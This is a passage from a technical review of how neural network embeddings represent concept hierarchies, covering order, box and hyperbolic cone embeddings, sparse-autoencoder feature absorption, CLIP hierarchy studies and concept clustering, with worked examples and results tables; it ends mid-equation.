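Nava and Wyart explain hierarchical geometry by how often words occur near each other. They assume that this frequency, relative to chance, depends only on how many steps apart two words are in WordNet. A parent and child are one step apart, and two siblings are two steps apart. In Wikipedia, a measure close to the logarithm of the relative frequency fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps d, and the fitted curve was

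f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 d).

If the dot products of the word vectors reproduce this pattern, the main directions of variation follow the tree from coarse to fine. In Nava and Wyart's example, a small tree of organisms, all the words have the same sign along the first direction. The second direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. The splits are clean because the tree is symmetric. Every plant word is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so a contrast between birds and fish cancels out for the plants. Broad splits come first because they involve more words.

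The tests used trees of 15 words, with two children for every parent, and sampled up to 5,000 trees under each of 21 root concepts. For both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma's unembeddings, the main directions matched the predicted ones much better than they did after shuffling. The match was much weaker for activations in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, so a hierarchy that is clear in a model's output vectors may be less clear in its middle layers.

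The fitted curve also allows an idealised calculation of where a parent word lies. Suppose the vectors follow the curve exactly. Dividing f(d) by f(0) gives a cosine of x = exp(−1.235) ≈ 0.29 between parent and child and x² ≈ 0.08 between siblings. The cosine between the parent and the average of its k children is then

x√k / √(1 + (k − 1)x²).

This is 0.39 for two children and 0.69 for ten. Both values are lower than those in the earlier table because a child word here has much less in common with its parent word. Averaging over more children removes more of what is specific to each one, and with only two children most of it remains.

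The average of ten children is much closer to the parent (cosine 0.69) than to the grandparent (0.20). With two children, however, the average is closer to each child (0.74) than to the parent (0.39), and the parent becomes the closest word only with five or more children. A procedure that names a merged pair after the nearest word would therefore pick one of the two children unless it excluded them. Real words scatter around the fitted curve, so these numbers indicate the size of the problem but don't predict the result for a particular parent such as "vehicle".

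In this calculation, the offset from a parent word to a child word isn't perpendicular to the parent's vector. The offset from "animal" to "bird" would have a cosine of −0.60 with "animal". But if the vector for "animal" is the average of the word itself and its children, the cosine is about −0.04, whether there are two children or ten. The word "animal" and the set of all animal words therefore have different vectors, and only the set's vector is nearly perpendicular to its offsets.

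Nava and Wyart ran Park and colleagues' full procedure on vectors built from the fitted curve and got nearly perpendicular offsets, as in Gemma. Randomly chosen parents gave clearly different results. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry is real but needs no mechanism specific to hierarchies, because word-pair statistics are enough to produce it. This is compatible with Park's reply to his critics, since animal words still have something in common in this account. But it weakens the inference from right angles to steering, because vectors can have this geometry even if the model doesn't use it to keep "animal" fixed while switching from "bird" to "fish".

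### Parent features that fail to fire

If the activation for a truck is the sum of a "vehicle" part and a "truck" part, a sparse autoencoder should find a dictionary vector for "vehicle" that is active for every vehicle. In practice, such vectors are often inactive for some of the cases they should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this with the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. They found dictionary vectors that seemed to represent "starts with S" but stayed inactive for certain words that do, such as "short". A vector specific to the word carried the information about its first letter instead. They called this "feature absorption", and changing the size or sparsity of the autoencoder didn't solve it.

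This happens because training rewards the autoencoder for using few vectors at a time. With "vehicle" at (1, 0, 0) and "truck" at (1, 1, 0), the autoencoder can reconstruct a truck from two dictionary vectors, one for the parent and one for the offset, or it can store (1, 1, 0) as a single vector. Training favors the single vector, so the vector for "vehicle" comes to mean "vehicle other than a truck".

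An inactive parent feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the child as an instance of the parent. The activation still contains the shared part, which a linear classifier can find, and the stored "truck" vector has a cosine of 0.71 with "vehicle". A hierarchy based on which features are active together would miss this link, but comparing the vectors' directions could still reveal it.

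Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced absorption by training nested dictionaries, though this made reconstruction slightly worse. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself, so it can't rely on a more specific vector in a larger dictionary to represent trucks. However, Chanin and colleagues (2025) described in *Feature Hedging* how an autoencoder whose dictionary is too small merges features that tend to occur together. In the three-dimensional example, suppose trucks at (1, 1, 0) and boats at (1, 0, 1) are equally common and only one vector is available for both. The best direction for reconstructing them is then their average, (1, ½, ½), even though the part they share is (1, 0, 0).

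## Parents that contain their children or lie nearer a root

Cosine distance is symmetric, but the is-a relation only goes one way. A rule that uses only distance, such as "A is a kind of B if they are less than 0.3 apart", gives the same result for "dogs are animals" and "animals are dogs", so it gets one of them wrong.

A distance rule also doesn't guarantee that is-a relations carry through a chain. If "fire engine" is 40 degrees from "truck" and "truck" is 40 degrees from "vehicle", "fire engine" can be up to 80 degrees from "vehicle". At 80 degrees, a rule with a 50-degree limit would count a fire engine as a truck and a truck as a vehicle, but would not count a fire engine as a vehicle. Order embeddings, box embeddings and entailment cones avoid both problems by encoding generality in the geometry.

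### Comparing coordinates

*Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues, 2015) gives each concept a vector of nonnegative numbers. A is a kind of B if every coordinate of A is at least as large as the same coordinate of B. If "vehicle" is at (1, 1), "truck" at (4, 2) and "boat" at (2, 5), then trucks and boats count as vehicles, but vehicles don't count as trucks. The origin has the smallest possible coordinates, so it is the parent of everything.

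In this geometry, a parent can't lie between its children. Each of its coordinates must be no larger than the same coordinate of every child, but the average of two different numbers is always larger than the smaller one. The average of "truck" and "boat" is (3, 3.5), which is a kind of vehicle but can't be the parent of either. *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (2018) points out that the most specific possible parent of two concepts takes the smaller number in each coordinate, which gives (2, 2) for "truck" and "boat".

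During training, the model pays a penalty for each coordinate in which a parent exceeds its child:

E(child, parent) = ‖max(0, parent − child)‖²

For "a truck is a vehicle" the penalty is 0, and for "a vehicle is a truck" it is 3² + 1² = 10.

Vendrov and colleagues trained 50-dimensional vectors on the 838,073 direct and indirect is-a pairs in WordNet, holding out 4,000 for testing. The model had to distinguish true pairs from false ones, which were made by replacing one of the two concepts with a random one. It was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 84.2% for a version that used cosine distance and 88.2% for chaining together the known links. Cosine distance is symmetric, so it can't distinguish "a dog is an animal" from "an animal is a dog", but random replacement rarely produces such reversed pairs. The cosine version's lower score therefore probably has another cause, such as the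 difficulty of placing a very general concept close to thousands of descendants that must stay apart from each other. Because the vectors were trained only on WordNet, the result shows what this geometry can represent, but not where a network trained on images or text places parent concepts.

### One box inside another

In an order embedding, a concept's region includes every point whose coordinates are all at least as large as the concept's. Any two of these regions overlap, so order embeddings can't represent that two concepts, such as truck and teaspoon, have no members in common. Box embeddings solve this by giving each concept an upper limit as well as a lower one in every dimension. A is a kind of B if A's box lies entirely inside B's.

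| Concept | First dimension | Second dimension | Centre | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | (5, 5) | 100 |
| Truck | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Boat | 6 to 8 | 1 to 3 | (7, 2) | 4 |

The "truck" and "boat" boxes are both inside "vehicle" and don't overlap, so nothing is both a truck and a boat. Areas can also represent probabilities. All of the "truck" box is inside "vehicle", so a truck is certain to be a vehicle. But "truck" takes up 4% of "vehicle", so a vehicle has a 4% chance of being a truck.

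The average of the two children's centres is (4.5, 2), about 3 units from the centre of "vehicle". If "vehicle" were the smallest box that holds both children, spanning 1 to 8 on the first axis and 1 to 3 on the second, its centre would be at that average. Both boxes satisfy the membership rule, so a parent box may or may not be centred between its children.

The coverage claim, however, always holds for boxes, because a box is convex. As with a linear classifier, this is a disadvantage if a non-vehicle such as "horse" lies between "truck" and "boat", because any "vehicle" box containing both would also contain "horse".

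### Cones that open away from a root

If every concept in a tree has two children, the number of concepts doubles at each level and reaches 1,024 ten steps below the root. A flat plane has little room for them, because a circle's circumference grows only in proportion to its radius. In a hyperbolic plane, the circumference grows exponentially. A circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63 in the flat plane and about 69,000 in a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1. A model that uses hyperbolic space can therefore place general concepts near the origin and still have room for their many descendants farther out.

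Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018) proposed entailment cones for this purpose. To test whether "dog" belongs to "animal", one draws a line from the root to "animal" and extends it outward. The angle at "animal" between this extension and the line to "dog" is called the exterior angle. "Dog" is a kind of "animal" if the exterior angle is no larger than the half-angle θ of the cone. The cones of specific concepts are narrower, which makes the rule transitive. The flat-space version of the formula is

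sin θ = ε / (distance of the parent from the root),

where ε is a constant.

Suppose the root is at (0, 0), "animal" is at (1, 0) and ε is 0.5, so that the cone of "animal" has a half-angle of 30 degrees. If "dog" is at (3, 0.5), its exterior angle from "animal" is 14 degrees, so it lies inside the cone and is classed as a kind of animal. The cone of "dog" has a half-angle of 9 degrees, and the exterior angle of "animal" from "dog" is 175 degrees, so "animal" lies outside that cone and isn't classed as a kind of dog.

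The parent is the tip of its cone and all its children lie beyond it, so it can't be between them. With "cat" at (3, −0.5), the average of "dog" and "cat" is (3, 0), which is two units farther from the root than "animal". But the average and "animal" lie in the same direction from the root, so the cosine distance between them is zero. A test of the averaging claim that uses cosine distance therefore can't distinguish a parent in the middle of its children from one closer to the root.

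### Looking for a root in CLIP

Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2024), in *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations*, tested whether models like CLIP place general concepts nearer a root, even though nothing in their training refers to a hierarchy.

Alper and Averbuch-Elor used CLIP's embedding of an empty text as the root, since an empty caption could go with almost any image. In their "radial embedding" framework, a text is more general the closer it is to this root, and a smaller exterior angle means a stronger is-a relation. Unlike entailment cones, the framework sets no fixed limit on the angle. The origin wouldn't work as the root because CLIP's vectors all have length one and are therefore equally far from it. Exterior angles measured from the origin also couldn't show which of two texts is more general, because the angle is 90 degrees plus half the angle between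 the two vectors, whichever text is treated as the parent.

They also built a dataset, HierarCaps, in which each image has four increasingly specific captions, such as "animal", "goat", "goat on island" and a full sentence about what the goat is eating. A language model wrote the shorter captions for 73,000 training images, and a second model checked that each caption implies the more general one before it. The researchers reviewed and corrected the captions for the 1,000 test images by hand.

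The table gives results before and after fine-tuning on HierarCaps. "Caption order" is the rank correlation between a caption's distance from the root and its correct position, where 1 is perfect. HyperLex scores pairs of words by how strongly one is a kind of the other, and the table gives the correlation with these scores. BREEDS is a set of ImageNet photographs, each with a general and a specific label, and the table gives the share of images for which the correct pair of labels was among the model's top five.

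| Model | Caption order | HyperLex | BREEDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Base | 0.89 → 0.99 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| OpenCLIP Huge | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.06 → 0.37 | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| ALIGN | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.35 → 0.44 | 0.52 → 0.58 |

Before fine-tuning, CLIP Base puts about 94% of caption pairs in the right order. But more specific captions are also longer, and a longer text may be farther from an empty one regardless of its meaning. To check for this, Alper and Averbuch-Elor tested the fine-tuned model on images whose two most general captions have the same number of words. Its scores barely changed, although the other two captions could still be longer. They also trained a text encoder from random weights on HierarCaps alone. It scored 0.93 on caption order but only 0.11 on HyperLex, so a high score on caption order doesn't require much knowledge of which words name subtypes of others.

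HyperLex is the better test of the is-a relation because it consists of single words. CLIP Base gets moderate results on it, while OpenCLIP Huge, the largest model tested, scores close to zero. Methods trained specifically on word hierarchies reach 0.59 to 0.69.

Finding that parents lie nearer the root than their children wouldn't show that the parents lie outside the area between those children, because an exact average of the children can also be nearer the root. Suppose any two specific concepts have a cosine of 0.5 and the root points in the direction they all share. Each concept is then 0.77 from the root, while the average of ten of them, rescaled to length one, is 0.31 away. Alper and Averbuch-Elor motivate their method by saying that "animal" should be centrally located because it is close to many different animals, which is much like the reasoning behind the averaging claim.

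Fine-tuning changes only the text encoder. It reduces the exterior angle from a caption to a more specific one that implies it, and increases the angle to a caption that contradicts it. Another loss term keeps the embeddings close to their original positions, and performance on ordinary image search and classification hardly changed. The large improvement from a single pass through the data suggests that the models already had much of the necessary information. However, the arrangement after fine-tuning partly results from training on a hierarchy.

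### Concept bottlenecks with cones

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) later retested the fine-tuned CLIP and found a drawback. The paper studied classifiers that first score an image on a list of concepts and then predict its class from those scores alone, which lets a user see which concepts led to a prediction and correct them. For every active specific concept, such as "school", it checked whether the parent, such as "building", was active too.

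On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, the parent was active in 63% of cases with ordinary CLIP and 80% with the fine-tuned version, at the loosest threshold for counting a concept as active. At the strictest threshold, both figures were 14%. Limited to five concepts, the classifier was 40.0% accurate with ordinary CLIP and 26.9% accurate with the fine-tuned version. This loss did not appear on the standard benchmarks in the original study.

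Uyterlinde and colleagues' own method starts from HyCoCLIP, a hyperbolic model trained on about 20 million image–text pairs to place specific content inside the cones of more general content. They leave the model unchanged and score each concept by how deep the image lies within its cone:

activation = max(0, η − exterior angle / half-angle of the cone)

For a cone with a half-angle of 30 degrees and η = 1.4, an image at 21 degrees has a ratio of 21/30 = 0.7 and an activation of 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7. An image at 36 degrees is outside the cone but still has an activation of 0.2, because this η effectively widens the cone by 40%. The experiments mostly used η values of 1.4 and 1.5.

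The table compares this rule with cosine similarity, the usual way to score concepts. The first column of results is for a flat CLIP trained on the same data as HyCoCLIP.

| Dataset | Concepts allowed | Flat CLIP, cosine | HyCoCLIP, cosine | HyCoCLIP, cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 48.9% | 34.6% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | No limit | 67.9% | 69.5% | 72.2% |
| SUN397 | 10 | 53.4% | 44.2% | 58.3% |
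| SUN397 | No limit | 70.5% | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 15.3% | 15.5% | 34.6% |
| ImageNet | No limit | 55.3% | 57.9% | 58.1% |

Cones help most when the classifier can use few concepts. With no limit, they add only 0.2 percentage points on SUN397 and ImageNet over cosine similarity on the same embeddings. They also make the active concepts more consistent. On SUN397, the parent of an active concept was also active 84% of the time at the loosest threshold, compared with 44% for cosine similarity. At the strictest threshold, the figures were 17% and 5%.

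If the cones were properly nested, the score would be 100%, since an image inside the "school" cone would also be inside the "building" cone. The method's calibration shows how far the model is from this. Uyterlinde and colleagues took 4,504 parent–child pairs from WordNet and measured how much wider each parent's cone would have to be to include the child. The average factor was about 8.62 × (n − 0.09), where n is the length of the parent's vector. For lengths of 0.27, 0.4 and 0.5, the widened cones have half-angles of 108, 105 and 107 degrees. A typical child therefore lies beside its parent, or slightly back toward the root, rather than beyond it, even though the sample included only pairs in which the parent was nearer the origin.

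When a user corrects the classifier by switching off a parent concept, the method treats every concept in the same widened cone as a descendant and switches it off too. In one example, the classifier mistook a locker room for a server room. Switching off "electrical equipment" also switched off "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment", which corrected the prediction. "Technical equipment" is arguably the more general term, so the method seems to have followed similarity here rather than the is-a relation. The method still fixed 19% more errors than the cosine baseline when simulated users switched off concepts that were absent from the image.

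These results don't show that ordinary models contain cones, because HyCoCLIP was trained with an objective that rewards them. When Uyterlinde and colleagues mapped a normally trained CLIP into hyperbolic space, all the concepts were equally far from the origin and had equally narrow cones. They had to roughly double η to make the method work, and it then relied mostly on angles, as cosine similarity does.

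### Searching down a tree of averages

Nguyen and colleagues also build a hierarchy into a classifier, but they use ordinary CLIP embeddings and define each parent as the average of its children. They set two conditions under which a method could reliably identify the concepts in an image:

- **Separate clusters.** All descendants of a concept must lie within a certain angle of it, as seen from the origin, and the resulting cones of siblings must not overlap.
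- **Perpendicular offsets.** Each child's offset must be at right angles to the parent, and the children must be equally far from each other.

Each cone in the first condition has its tip at the origin and its axis along the parent's direction, so the parent lies among its children rather than at the tip. Nguyen and colleagues construct an arrangement that meets both conditions and in which the children's offsets from the parent also sum to zero, so the parent is exactly the average of its children.

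Deep trees are hard to fit into these cones. The schedule that Nguyen and colleagues prove sufficient more than halves the angle at each level. Starting from 85 degrees, as in their simulated data, the angle would be below about 0.01 degrees at the fourteenth level, the depth of their WordNet tree. Real embeddings needn't follow this schedule, and in CLIP most branches of the ImageNet tree formed tight, well-separated clusters. Averaging explains the right angles but not these clusters, because the averages of randomly grouped classes would have wide, overlapping cones. The clusters support the similarity claim because they mean that classes with the same WordNet parent tend to be close together.

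To explain an image, the method writes its embedding as a sum of offsets along a path through the tree, for example:

cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

A standard algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks whichever vector best matches the part of the image embedding that is still unexplained, so it can choose both "animal" and "vehicle" for the same image. The hierarchical version considers only the children of the concept it just chose, and it follows several paths at once so that it can recover from an early mistake.

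On ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the hierarchical version identified the concepts on the correct path with higher precision and recall than the flat algorithm, at similar classification accuracy. With few training images per class, it was also more accurate than the other interpretable methods. Part of its advantage over the flat algorithm comes from the fact that it is given the tree that defines the correct answers. The tree doesn't explain all of the gain, because the hierarchical version also did better than a method that descends the same tree by choosing the nearest child at each step.

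The sum for "cat" adds the vector for "mammal" once and subtracts it once, so these results are weak evidence of where "mammal" lies in CLIP's embedding space. Running the method on a tree with shuffled parents would show how much its success depends on the parents being meaningful.

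## Concepts that form several clusters or overlap

A tree of averages represents each concept by one point, and boxes and cones give each concept one connected region. Both approaches suit a concept whose examples cluster around one center. If the examples form two or more separate clusters, the center may contain no examples or belong to another concept.

### An average with few examples near it

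Suppose embeddings had only one dimension, with boats normally distributed around −3 and trucks around +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the two are equally common, the average vehicle is at 0. Each bell curve has fallen to e^(−4.5), or 1.1%, of its peak there, so their combined density is about 2% of the density at the centre of either cluster.

Now suppose horses lie around 0, also with a standard deviation of 1. The average vehicle then coincides with the average horse. About 68% of horses lie within one unit of this point, but only 2.3% of vehicles do. A classifier that compares images with the two averages can't distinguish vehicles from horses, and a procedure that names parents after the nearest concept would label the vehicle concept "horse".

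The average of the boat and truck centroids is still the centroid of all vehicles, so the averaging claim is arithmetically correct, but this point doesn't represent vehicles well. No other single point does much better, because any point close to most boats is far from nearly all trucks. Two points work well. If "vehicle" has one point at −3 and another at +3, assigning each image to the nearest point correctly classifies 93% of vehicles and 87% of horses.

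Two groups with different centres don't always form two peaks. Put the centres of two equally large groups at −a and +a, both with standard deviation σ. Their combined density is proportional to

exp(−(x − a)² / 2σ²) + exp(−(x + a)² / 2σ²).

The average of two equal bell curves centred at −a and a, each with standard deviation σ, is symmetric, so its slope at 0 is zero. Its second derivative there has the same sign as a² − σ², so the density dips in the middle if a is larger than σ. Two equal bell curves therefore give two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

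| Distance between centres (in standard deviations) | Density at the average, relative to the peaks | Examples within one standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 68% |
| 2 | 100% | 48% |
| 3 | 64% | 30% |
| 4 | 27% | 16% |
| 6 | 2% | 2% |

If one group is much larger, the average moves toward it. With nine trucks for every boat, the average is at 2.4, well inside the truck cluster and 5.4 away from the centre of the boats. The average then describes most vehicles well but describes boats poorly.

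In a real embedding space, horses could be level with the midpoint between boats and trucks but far from it in another direction. In many dimensions, a lack of examples near the average is also weak evidence of separate clusters. In a single round cluster with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 512 dimensions, nearly all examples lie between 20 and 25 units from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre. A better test is to project images that were not used to find the clusters onto the line between two suspected clusters and look for a dip in density between them.

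### Outliers, overlap and shared names

A few stray examples can move an average without forming a cluster. If 95 of 100 truck images lie at 3 and the other five lie at −17, perhaps because of labelling errors, the average is 2, but the median is still 3. This matters less for embeddings of length one, because two of them are never more than 2 apart, so replacing 5% of the images can shift their plain average by at most 0.1.

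Overlap with another concept is a different kind of failure, because each concept's average may still describe its own examples well. Overlap between siblings interferes more with telling them apart than with locating their parent. Suppose trucks average 3 and cars average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The parent's average, 3.5, is surrounded by examples of both, but assigning each image to the nearest average would label 31% of trucks as cars.

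A word with several meanings can also produce separate clusters. Images labelled "crane" could show a bird or a machine. Boats and trucks are both vehicles, but the most specific parent of the two cranes is something like "physical object", and averaging birds and machines would be a poor way to represent that. It is better to treat the two cranes as separate concepts with different names. Someone has to look at the images to decide when a label needs splitting this way, because near and distant cars could also form two clusters under one label.

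### One vector per image

A method that learns one vector from many images tends to hide small groups. In an example from Mikriukov and colleagues, ten of 100 images of a concept show a particular variant, and a random sample of ten images has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing seven or more of that variant. The researchers therefore learned a separate vector from each image.

As in Net2Vec, the vector has one weight per filter, chosen so that the weighted sum of the filters' maps shows where the concept is. Here, the weights come from a single image and a mask of the pixels that show the concept.

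The study covered four image classifiers (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN) and two object detectors (YOLOv5 and DETR). The researchers used 3,212 masks from the MS COCO dataset for 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals. They added 2,147 masks from PASCAL VOC, whose scenes are simpler, and 165 images of capybaras, an animal that none of the networks had seen in training.

They looked for groups among the vectors in two ways. First, they merged similar vectors step by step, each time choosing the merger that added the least variance within clusters, to produce a dendrogram, a tree that shows the order of the mergers. Second, they compressed the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP and fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a sum of bell curves. They used a statistical criterion that penalises complexity to choose the number of curves, up to a maximum of 40.

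The researchers found groups of near, middle-distance and distant cars in the dendrograms of the two detectors, but only the near and middle-distance groups in those of the four classifiers. The researchers suggest that the classifiers lack the distant group because they were trained on ImageNet, where objects usually fill much of the picture, and because their deeper layers have a low resolution. Vectors for "person" formed groups by activity, such as tennis, skiing or surfing. "Truck" included vans, pickups and semi-trailers.

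These groups may not be separate clusters with a dip in density between them. The researchers chose by hand where to cut the dendrogram for "car", and cutting a dendrogram can give three branches even if the data form a single peak. A car's distance from the camera varies continuously, so "near", "middle" and "far" could be parts of one long cloud. The Gaussian mixtures don't depend on a hand-picked cut, but the researchers note that compressing the data to two dimensions distorts it. Measuring the density between the groups in the original space would help to determine whether they are separate.

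The vectors also depend on the background, because the weights only have to separate the concept from whatever else is in that image. A cat on a sofa and a cat on grass could get different vectors even if the network represents the two cats in the same way. Noise can also change the vectors. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range left them almost unchanged in most layers, where their correlation with the original vectors was 0.91 or more, but in SWIN's last layer the correlation fell to 0.79. Some of the spread among the vectors may therefore have little to do with kinds of car.

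### Clusters that mix concepts

Mikriukov and colleagues measured overlap by clustering the vectors of all concepts together and calculating the clusters' purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. If all 19 MS COCO concepts were equally frequent, a single cluster containing every vector would have a purity of about 5%. The clustering produced 17 to 21 clusters on average, with the following purities.

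| Network | Middle layer | Deep layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 26% | 26% | 30% |
| EfficientNet | 27% | 37% | 47% |
| ViT | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| SWIN | – | 46% | 61% |
| YOLOv5 | 35% | 43% | 31% |
| DETR | 40% | 48% | 22% |

In the classifiers, purity was highest in the last layer, but in the detectors it peaked in an earlier layer. Even at the highest purity, 61%, almost four in ten vectors were in a cluster where another concept was more common. On PASCAL VOC, the highest purity was 72%, again in SWIN's last layer.

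The researchers also measured each concept's separation, which is the smallest distance between its vectors and those of any other concept, divided by the average distance within the concept. At the one layer reported for each of the six networks, separation was 0.05 to 0.14 for "car" and 0.04 to 0.12 for "truck", but 0.36 to 0.78 for "zebra". Because the measure uses the smallest distance, a single pair of images can determine the score. Some objects in the data are labeled both "car" and "truck", and one such object is enough to bring the separation of both concepts close to zero. The low scores therefore show that the two concepts touch, but not how much they overlap.

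The mixing was mostly between similar concepts. In the dendrograms, animals and vehicles occupied different regions, and the capybaras were among the other animals, sometimes in the same cluster as bears. Mixing of this kind is less of a problem for broad parent concepts. If a network confuses cars with trucks but keeps both far from animals, the average of cars and trucks is still among the vehicles.

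### How much a single vector loses

Mikriukov and colleagues then tested how well different vectors locate a concept in MS COCO images. The score is the area where the predicted and true masks overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. These are the results for each network's last layer.

| Network | One vector trained on all images | Average of all per-image vectors | Best-matching cluster average | Each image's own vector |
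|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| DETR | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| ViT | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| SWIN | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Each image's own vector was trained on that image's mask, so the last column shows roughly the best score a vector can get. The single vector trained on all images reaches 72% of that score in MobileNetV3, 79% in YOLOv5 and at least 92% in the other four networks.

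In the last layer, using one vector per cluster does better than using the trained vector in three networks and worse in three. In the deep layer, it does better in five of the six. This comparison may favour the cluster averages, since each image gets the average that matches it best.

These results help to explain why Schwalbe and colleagues cite the study in support of single vectors and, later in the same paper, for concepts that violate their assumptions. Mikriukov and colleagues emphasise the violations. For finding a concept in an image, the table supports the reading that favours single vectors, because one well-trained vector loses little in most networks.

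The averaging claim also requires the average to be a good vector. The average of all the per-image vectors scores only 37% to 89% as high as the single trained vector, even though both consist of one vector per concept. This is a reason for caution about averaging, but it doesn't directly test Schwalbe and colleagues' method, which averages embeddings of whole images. The per-image vectors here are classifier weights that depend on the background, and none of the six networks is a vision-language model.

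Representing a concept by several cluster averages makes it more complicated to use. This method needs a mask for every image, and hierarchical clustering time grows with the square of the number of vectors. Researchers also have to choose the number of clusters or a rule for finding it. The distance from "car" to "truck" no longer has a single value, and a parent's average depends on whether each cluster is weighted equally or by its number of images.

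### Regions with curved boundaries

Another option is to represent the concept by a region that contains all its clusters, instead of by points. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) proposed this in *Concept Activation Regions* for concepts that no flat boundary can separate from their counterexamples. Their example is a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The network's last step works only if flat boundaries separate the four classes, but it doesn't require a flat boundary with the two striped animals on one side and lions and cows on the other.

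For example, suppose tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any two of these classes. But the striped animals and the animals without stripes have the same average, (0, 0), so the difference between the averages gives no direction for "striped", and no linear classifier can correctly label all four classes as striped or not.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a weaker requirement, which they call concept smoothness. If two points are close together in a dense part of the space, both should have the concept or both should lack it. To make this precise, they use a kernel, a function κ that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. The concept's density at a point h is

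ρ(h) = average of κ(h, examples) − average of κ(h, counterexamples).

If the concept's region is all points with positive density, the coverage claim is false. A counterexample on a line has one boat at −3, one truck at 3 and one horse at 0, with κ(h, h′) = exp(−(h − h′)² / 2). The density is 0.49 at the truck and −0.99 at the horse, and it changes sign at about −1.73 and 1.73. The region for "vehicle" therefore has two parts. The average of the vehicles lies in the gap between them, so it isn't classified as a vehicle.

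Computing the density requires comparing each new point with every example. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector classifier, which uses the same kernel but keeps only the examples that determine the boundary. If the kernel depends only on distance, rotating the embedding space doesn't affect the result.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on networks that recognise handwritten digits, abnormal heartbeats and 200 species of birds. The concepts included loops in digits, types of abnormal heartbeat and 112 attributes of birds, such as wing colour. For each concept, they trained the classifier on 200 examples and 200 counterexamples and tested it on new ones. It was substantially more accurate than a linear classifier, especially in the deeper layers. They attribute the larger difference there to the smaller number of dimensions, which gives a flat boundary fewer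 ways to separate the examples from the counterexamples.

Some of these concepts resemble parents. For example, a digit with a loop can be a 0 or an 8, and the network learned to tell these digits apart, not to group them. The curved boundary's advantage suggests that a parent's children can lie in several places with other classes between them, as in the horse example.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also calculated the share of each class that falls inside a concept's region and compared it with the share that people labeled as having the concept. They made the same comparison for the standard score based on concept activation vectors.

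| Data | Correlation with human labels, regions | Correlation with human labels, vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison exaggerates the benefit of curved boundaries. The vector-based score measures how often a small step in the concept's direction makes the network more confident in the class. A network can detect yellow wings without using them to identify a species, so this score needn't match how common yellow wings are. Counting the images on the positive side of the linear classifier's boundary would be fairer. The classifiers' accuracies on new images are therefore better evidence for the method than these correlations.

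A flat boundary is enough for some concepts. In another experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using records of 171,942 patients. They tested whether the network had learned the five grades that doctors use to describe how likely the cancer is to spread. Classifiers with a linear kernel, which draws a flat boundary, identified these grades with 90% to 100% accuracy.

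Mikriukov and colleagues object that even a curved boundary can't separate concepts that overlap, such as "car" and "truck". This is true, but concept smoothness only requires the concept to be mostly present on one side of the boundary and mostly absent on the other. When concepts overlap strongly, the method's region contains many errors, and the region alone isn't enough to tell which images belong to both concepts.

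The main drawback is that the concept no longer has a vector. One can't add a region to an activation, average it with another or calculate its cosine with "vehicle". Building a tree of concepts would require another way to compare regions, such as counting the images they share. The user also has to choose the kernel and its width. A narrow kernel can put a separate region around every example, while a wide one can join clusters that should stay apart. The classifier also doesn't list the clusters, so the user has to find out separately that "vehicle" consists of boats and trucks.

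### Finding sub-concepts inside a concept

*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduced Concept Splitting, which does look for such parts. It works on concept embedding models, the classifiers built to compute a new vector for every concept in every image. These models compute one vector for a concept's presence and one for its absence, then mix the two according to how likely the concept is to be present. They predict the label from the mixed vectors, and a user can correct a concept to see how the prediction changes.

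Suppose the model learned the concept "contains vegetables" from images labelled only yes or no. Concept Splitting collects the concept's vectors from all training images in which the model detects vegetables and trains a sparse autoencoder on them. One entry in the autoencoder's dictionary might be active mainly for images with onions and another for images with carrots. Each entry becomes a candidate sub-concept, and the images that activate it become its examples. A separate autoencoder does the same for images without vegetables.

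Unlike ordinary clustering, a dictionary allows an image to belong to several sub-concepts, which makes sense for a picture of a kitchen with both onions and carrots. But finding sub-concepts this way isn't evidence of separate clusters, because a dictionary can also describe directions of variation within a single cluster.

Hill and colleagues then train a second classifier in which the parent's vector for "present" comes from the vectors of its sub-concepts:

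parent = p₁ · child₁ + p₂ · child₂ + …

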